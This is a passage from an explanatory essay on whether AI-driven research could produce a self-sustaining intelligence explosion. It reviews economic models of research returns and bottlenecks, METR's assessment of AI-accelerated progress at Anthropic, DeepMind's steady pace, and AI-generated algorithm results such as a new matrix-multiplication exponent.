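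But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, which kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research computing divided by the computing it uses for training. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that staff could not replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

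Each version has a different condition for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above one, *r* must exceed one, as in the familiar condition. If σ is one, *r* must exceed one divided by labour's share of research, which is 3 if computing makes up two thirds. If σ is below one, β must be negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

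### Why the estimates do not settle it

Whitfill and Wu leave open which version is right. The baseline has better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the baseline were correctly specified. They also warn that they have only a few years of data from four companies, and that their model treats all labour as equal in quality.

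The figures for research computing are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and experiments took the rest. The estimate of σ would not change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, but it would if the true ratio changed over time. The problem is worst for the frontier version, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

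The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. A different calculation lowered it to 0.89, just below the threshold of one. It stayed above one when the data came only from DeepMind, left out 2024 or started in 2020.

Even if σ is close to zero, more intelligent researchers might get more out of the same computers. If they can predict how a method will perform at full size from a run a thousandth as large, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model but hold it constant, so it cannot contribute to an explosion. If AI systems became steadily better than people at such predictions, the supply of useful experiments would grow with their intelligence.

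Better algorithms can also reduce the computing each experiment needs. In the frontier version this has no effect, because companies use the gains to make their best models more capable and then want to run experiments on models of that capability. But a company could keep testing ideas on models of a fixed capability, which would need less computing each year. If the computing needed per experiment fell as fast as the computing needed for AI labour, both inputs would double together, and research effort would double whatever the value of σ. An *r* above one would then be enough for acceleration again. However, a method that works on last year's kind of model may not work on this year's.

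Over a longer period, the supply of computing power can grow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This could sustain an acceleration even if software improvements alone could not, though it would be slower.

### More tasks and more output per task

Human labour is a bottleneck as long as AI cannot do some research tasks. Jones's equation does not include this bottleneck, because in it enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one.

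In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research instead consists of many tasks, and progress in AI has two effects:

- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much output AI produces from a unit of computing on those tasks. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

The number of human researchers and the amount of computing for running AI both stay fixed. The tasks are complements, so too little work on some limits the value of the others. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, taken from an earlier model of AI automation. The table applies his formula to different combinations of capability and efficiency. It measures AI labour in multiples of the human workforce, and its entries are research output in multiples of what the humans would produce alone.

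| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | about 134,000 |

An intelligence explosion needs both the efficiency and the capability of AI to keep improving, because improving either alone has a limited effect. If AI can do only half the tasks, raising AI labour from ten times the human workforce to an unlimited amount increases output only from 4.3 to 5.9, because people still have to do the other half. If AI labour stays at ten times the human workforce, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds nothing to output, because the same amount of labour is spread over more tasks.

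The bottom row also shows how Thorstad's tenfold limit depends on how easily tasks can replace one another. If they could not do so at all, unlimited AI labour on nine-tenths of them would raise output exactly tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.61, the limit is 366-fold. Tenfold is therefore the lowest limit for a process in which nine-tenths of the work can be automated.

In the model, an explosion occurs if and only if efficiency returns and capability returns are both above one. Efficiency returns are a version of *r*. Capability returns are the number of times the limit in the bottom row doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two determines how strongly progress accelerates. AI never takes over every task, but an explosion is still possible because the share of tasks left to humans can shrink fast enough to stop holding research back.

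### From time horizons to capability returns

Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best systems has doubled every 131 days, which is about sevenfold a year.
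2. Better software accounts for 46 per cent of this growth, and more computing for training accounts for the rest. With fixed hardware, the time horizon would therefore grow about 2.4-fold a year.
3. In METR's data on how long tasks take people, each doubling of the time horizon covers about 60 per cent of the work that remained out of reach. At the rate in step 2, the share of work that only humans can do would shrink about 3.2-fold a year.
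4. With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, the limit that this share places on research output would double 4.3 times a year. Staff at leading AI companies doubled about 1.24 times a year, and dividing one rate by the other gives capability returns of 3.45.

The corresponding figure for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold, so on these estimates an explosion would occur. Capability appears to exceed the threshold by a comfortable margin.

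The margin for capability depends on little data. The 60 per cent in step 3 comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks that took more than one hour reduces capability returns to about 1.4. Setting the elasticity between tasks to zero has nearly the same effect, and making both changes reduces them to about 0.5.

METR's tasks also differ from real research in that they are scored automatically, have a clear scope, and require little background knowledge of a project. If the last research tasks to be automated are hard because they are vague rather than long, AI could complete tasks of every length in the benchmark and still leave researchers with much of their work.

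### What 49 per cent means

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew random values for the six inputs 200,000 times. Efficiency returns were above one in 56 per cent of the draws and capability returns in 85 per cent. An explosion required both to be above one, which happened in 49 per cent. Only efficiency returns fell short in 37 per cent, only capability returns in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent.

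The 49 per cent is the share of explosions among draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is "not the probability" of an explosion. Different reasonable ranges would give a different share. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The figure therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency will grow.

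Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. This result is more robust because it does not depend on whether either return is above one. It is also somewhat surprising, since the usual worry about human bottlenecks is that AI will be unable to do some essential part of research. In these estimates, a shortage of AI labour is the greater risk to an explosion.

Tadepalli's model leaves out computing for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's frontier version is right, progress could slow down even in draws where both returns are well above one. The model also leaves out some possibilities that favour an explosion. An AI system much better than any human at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient at that task, and the model cannot describe what happens if AI takes over research completely. Nobody has measured how large the effects of these omissions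 are.

### Temporary spurts

Even a real acceleration can end early. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which overall efficiency depends on two algorithms and AI is good at improving only one of them. If total compute is the sum of what the two algorithms use, the unimproved one eventually uses nearly all of it, and further progress on the other barely improves overall efficiency.

Suppose AI can improve the algorithm that accounts for 90 per cent of the cost. The algorithm's efficiency doubles in the first year, and each later doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before. The table shows how fast overall efficiency grows during each doubling.

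| Doubling | Length in months | Growth in overall efficiency, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 82% |
| 2 | 9 | 102% |
| 3 | 6.8 | 113% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 107% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 87% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 63% |

For more than two years, overall progress speeds up just as it would at the start of an intelligence explosion. It then slows, even though AI is improving its own algorithm faster than ever, and the total gain cannot exceed tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

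An algorithm can also have its own ceiling. If a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that share. Other kinds of algorithm have already improved by several factors of ten and might do so again. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making trained models run faster, and to help less with new designs for neural networks, where checking takes more. They suggest that researchers record which kinds of algorithm AI is improving, to help distinguish a spurt from a lasting acceleration. A single growth rate for all AI progress cannot show that difference.

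### Narrow skills and Chalmers's correlation problem

An acceleration could also last but be confined to a few skills, because the feedback loop requires only the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these capabilities "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". AI might become extraordinarily good at optimising code, proving theorems and doing other work that a computer can check, while improving slowly at work where success is hard to define. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

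Chalmers's formal argument faces the same problem, because it depends on the self-amplifying capacity being correlated with the capacities people care about. Without that correlation, there could be an explosion in programming ability alone. He replied that better designers might build systems with capacities the designers themselves lacked.

Whether this reply works depends on why the other capacities lag behind. If they lag only because programmers have not tried to build systems with good judgement, better programmers could build such systems. But if nobody has suitable training data, or any way to tell good judgement from bad without waiting years for the results, a better programmer would face the same problem. It could help design ways to collect the data, but it would still have to wait for the results.

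Narrow progress might also spread. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to do well on benchmarks could discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, or that let a model keep learning while people use it. Either would make the shortage of data less important, and a narrow acceleration could then quickly become broad. So a lag in broad capabilities early in an acceleration would be weak evidence that they would always lag.

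### Where growth would have to stop

Every process of growth eventually meets a limit. Thorstad takes his examples from computer chips. Packing more transistors into the same area requires more energy, and too much energy makes the chip overheat. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and at smaller sizes quantum effects make them unreliable. He concludes that any way of improving AI will eventually run into resource limits and the laws of physics, and that growth will probably slow even where engineers find ways around them.

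These are limits on how densely engineers can pack transistors, so they bear mainly on explosions that need better chips. A software intelligence explosion uses the chips that already exist, and companies can add computing power by buying more chips of the same density. Ord gives a longer list of possible ceilings. Roughly from the nearest to the most distant, they are:

- **The starting system.** Flaws in the first AI to improve itself could stop the process early.
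- **Training data.** Existing data contain little about many skills, especially knowledge that people do not put into words.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program for the same computer.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one of the roughly 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and reaching the others would take a long time.
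- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

Ord notes that people often assume an intelligence explosion would continue to the last of these ceilings and produce a near-perfect reasoner. If it stopped at an earlier one, the result would be much less capable, and explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels.

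Good's and Chalmers's conclusions depend on how far the ceiling is above human level. Chalmers (2010) accepted that speed and intelligence both have physical limits, but thought human thinking was unlikely to be anywhere near them.

A ceiling well above the target would hardly delay an explosion. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and follows the standard S-shaped curve, growing exponentially at first and then slowing as it approaches a ceiling. Ord uses this curve as his example of how growth runs out. The table shows how much longer a hundredfold gain takes than it would with no ceiling.

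| Ceiling | Extra time to reach 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 200 | 15% |
| 101 | 100% |

Even a ceiling of 101, barely above the hundredfold target, only doubles the time. If the gain would otherwise take two years, it takes four, well within the decades Chalmers allowed. A ceiling of 50 would make his conclusion false on this scale, although a system 50 times as intelligent as a human might have many of the same practical consequences. The laws of physics are very unlikely to impose a ceiling that low, but a shortage of training data or a flaw in the starting system might.

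## What AI-assisted research has shown so far

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research for people to look for an effect on its pace. There is fairly good evidence that AI has sped up research at one company, but so far nothing shows that the speed-up would sustain itself. It could be a one-off, in which the rate of research rises and then holds steady or falls back. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the rate would keep rising even if staff and computing stopped growing.

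### Anthropic's faster pace

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

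The published part of the case uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

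Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a single jump much harder to believe. The best evidence against a single jump therefore comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

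METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check the 80 per cent guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI, according to Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*), and the analysis behind its finding that no bottleneck was yet in sight. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

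Anthropic's own figures are similar. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models. These figures all come from one company's data, so they do not independently confirm METR's estimate.

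The strongest challenge is to METR's figure of 80 per cent. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the logarithmic gain, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

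Any part of Anthropic's speed-up that came from extra computers is not evidence for a software intelligence explosion, though it could still contribute to the slower feedback loop that runs through revenue and chips.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing and organisational investment.

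A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This need not contradict the October report, which was about whether the rate of progress had changed, because AI could have supplied much of the extra research that even a steady pace requires. The article also links AI's help to more frequent releases, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

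If AI help explains Anthropic's pace, other companies with similarly capable AI should eventually speed up too. DeepMind's report and METR's lower figure for all developers are some evidence against a general speed-up. But Anthropic and DeepMind used different indices, and DeepMind may have delegated less of its research to AI.

### Speed-ups that fade, last or grow

Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra reasons that capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithmic progress speeds up, its speed has to triple for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes it became two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, achieving that speedup with the same compute takes four to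 nine times as much labour.

Even that would not be enough for long, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra guesses that AI must by now be making researchers about ten times as productive, and Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

Jones's equation shows how quickly the speedup from a fixed amount of AI help fades. Suppose *r* is 1 (with λ and β both at 0.6), and the number of human researchers and efficiency have both been growing 2.4-fold a year. If AI then makes every researcher 3.2 times as productive, efficiency at first grows twice as fast. The table leaves out experiments.

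| Years after the speed-up | Pace if AI's help stays the same (old pace = 1) | Productivity gain needed to keep the pace doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 1.4 | 7.6-fold |
| 2 | 1.2 | 18-fold |
| 3 | 1.1 | 44-fold |

A pace that stays doubled for years is therefore a sign that AI's contribution keeps growing, but not that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Suppose that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI more useful to researchers, which in time leads to a further 0.5 per cent gain, then 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. A feedback loop with this strength of one half eventually doubles the pace, and keeps it doubled for as long as staff and computing grow as before. If they stopped growing, progress would slow. A strength of 0.9 would make the pace ten times as fast. The loop would no longer depend on growth in staff and computing only if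 its strength were one or more.

So METR's estimate could be right even if the feedback loop at Anthropic is only half as strong as an explosion requires. Cotra observes that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. That would require a loop strength above one, which a doubled pace does not establish.

### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop in September 2026. They multiply three factors:

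- **The return to research, *r*.** They set it at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had been tripling every year.
- **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** Scores on the ECI rise by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles. The economists assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
- **The gain in research effort from more capable AI.** They had almost no evidence about this, so they asked how large it would have to be.

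If *r* is 1, doubling efficiency must double research effort. The 4.5 points together must therefore double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15 per cent per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point, so switching from the first to the second would have to raise the company's research productivity by about 15 per cent.

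Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's researchers were reporting a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over the 16 points, this puts the actual gain at an estimated 9 per cent per point. That implies a loop strength of 0.56, which would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast. The calibration and METR's finding are therefore compatible.

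The comparison does not depend on the scale, since another measure of capability would change the 15 and the 9 together.

The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for the period. It depends on self-reports such as the poll in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, where the median respondent among 130 research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make AI worth as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings, at four times the speed, which the post considers very unlikely. A METR survey of technical workers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. Even a true fourfold gain in labour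 would only double research effort if experiments matter as much as labour, which gives 4 per cent per point.

But an average doesn't show whether the benefit per point rose along the way. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight all of it, each of the last eight would have been worth 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising. One sign is that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Anthropic's models from 2025.

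Data from November do not settle whether the figure has passed 15 per cent. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report would average 15.5 per cent per point over 16 points, but the newest models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the average. The latest step alone, from fourfold to twelvefold, would exceed 15 per cent per point only if the newest models were less than about seven points ahead of Mythos Preview. Allowing for experiments halves the gain again.

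METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is closer to the experiment the economists asked for. METR randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the study compared two AI models, it didn't require people to imagine working without AI. The speed-up would exceed 15 per cent per point only if the two models were less than about four points apart. The study was a pilot with a single task, and AI is especially good at that kind of work.

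The same economists describe another way to estimate the missing factor, without self-reports. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one extra point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of an AI system. How much this adds to research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If the share is a tenth, a point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Even at the upper end of the range, the share would have to be just over half to reach the threshold. No company has published its share, though OpenAI's hundredfold increase in internal coding by AI suggests that the share is growing quickly.

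The threshold is just as uncertain because it depends on *r*. The table shows the threshold at the rates of algorithmic progress that the economists list, again assuming that research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Gain needed per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
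| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |

At the highest rate, 9 per cent would be enough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift such estimates by close to a factor of ten. Comparing 9 with 15 per cent therefore provides only weak evidence that the loop is below one. There is much better evidence that it has become stronger since early 2025.

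### A better designer on an old problem

Until 2026, progress on matrix multiplication algorithms looked like a clear case of fishing-out. The schoolbook method multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*³ steps. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.376 by 1990, but they lowered it by less than 0.005 over the next 34 years.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. It lowered the exponent by about 0.12, nearly 30 times the reduction people had achieved since 1990. On 24 November the company released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

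Progress on computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, followed the same pattern. The standard fast method takes about *n* log *n* steps. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI found a very slightly faster one in early October. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) reports that by late November OpenAI had proved that the fewest possible steps is about *n* times the square root of log *n*, at least for the standard kind of method, which uses only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers.

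These results weaken one inference from fishing-out, because they show that slow progress by people is a poor guide to how much a more capable designer would find. AI-assisted research found a large improvement in the exponent for matrix multiplication, although the human record had suggested that the exponent was almost as low as it could go.

The matrix multiplication results also show fishing-out in its most extreme form. Within about two months of first lowering the exponent, AI had proved that no further reduction was possible, so no future designer can improve on it, however intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues list a similar limit among the best evidence against acceleration: AI's independent work on improving algorithms may quickly run into diminishing returns. A more intelligent designer could still look for a way to train AI with fewer matrix multiplications, which would fit Chalmers's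 view that systems would keep switching to new methods as old ones ran out.

Neither result measures proportionality. Nobody can say by what percentage the AI was a better designer than the mathematicians, so the improvement can't be compared with a gain in design ability. The published results are also the successes, and some famous problems, such as P versus NP, remain open. Computers can also check proofs, so this work uses one of the narrow skills where AI should do best.

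The new matrix multiplication method will not necessarily make AI run faster. An exponent describes how the number of steps grows for very large inputs and ignores any fixed multiple. For matrices with 10,000 rows, roughly the size that large language models use, *n*³ is 1,000 times as large as *n*^2.25. If the new method's fixed multiple is more than 1,000 times that of the schoolbook method, the schoolbook method still needs fewer steps at that size. The earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have such large fixed multiples that nobody uses them. Counting steps also leaves out the time a chip spends moving numbers to and from memory.

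For the Fourier transform, the possible saving is small. With a million data points, the new count is lower by a factor of about 4.5, which a modest hidden multiple would cancel. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), which simplifies and strengthens a proof by an Anthropic model, offers an even smaller gain. Its method for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, this would save less than 2 per cent even with no hidden multiple. The result matters because many researchers had believed that no such improvement was possible.

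If someone turned the new matrix method into a practical one, AI training would become cheaper, since most of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication. But this would be a one-time gain in efficiency, and any lasting change in the pace of improvement would depend on what AI researchers did with the savings.

### Telling a speed-up from an acceleration

The table lists observations that would help to distinguish a one-off speed-up from a self-sustaining acceleration.

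| Observation | One-off speed-up | Self-sustaining acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace of progress over several years | Rises once, then levels off or falls back | Keeps rising |
| Pace when staff and computing stop growing | Slows down | Keeps rising |
| Gain in research effort per ECI point | Stays below the threshold, or falls below it again | Stays above the threshold |
| Length of each generation and size of its gains | Settle down after one change | Generations keep getting shorter or gains keep getting larger |
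| Which algorithms improve | A few kinds, some close to their limits | All the kinds that hold back overall efficiency |

The second row is the most decisive because it is close to the definition of self-sustaining acceleration. It is also the hardest to observe while companies are buying as many chips as they can. The closest substitute is to subtract the effect of growing staff and computing, as Tadepalli tries to do, but that requires figures Anthropic has not released.

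A rising growth rate can also mislead, because a total can speed up when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of leading AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a fairly constant 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic at 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. An index of AI progress that mixes fast- and slow-improving skills could speed up for the same reason.

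Repeating METR's assessment would test the first row. In the calculation above, a fixed amount of AI help doubles the pace at first, but the pace falls to 1.4 times the old rate within a year. If METR found in October 2027 that Anthropic's progress was still twice as fast as before October 2025, AI's contribution would probably have grown. If progress were four times as fast, a loop strength near or above one would be much more likely. The present estimate has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and a single estimate that imprecise could barely distinguish 1.4 from 2, so the test would need several years of data or better measures. Better measures may be hard to develop. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

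Randomised trials could give an answer sooner. METR could repeat its pilot with each new model, on tasks that include choosing research directions as well as speeding up code. It could then divide each gain by the difference in the models' ECI scores. It would take several such results, not just one comparison between two models, to show whether the value of an ECI point is rising.
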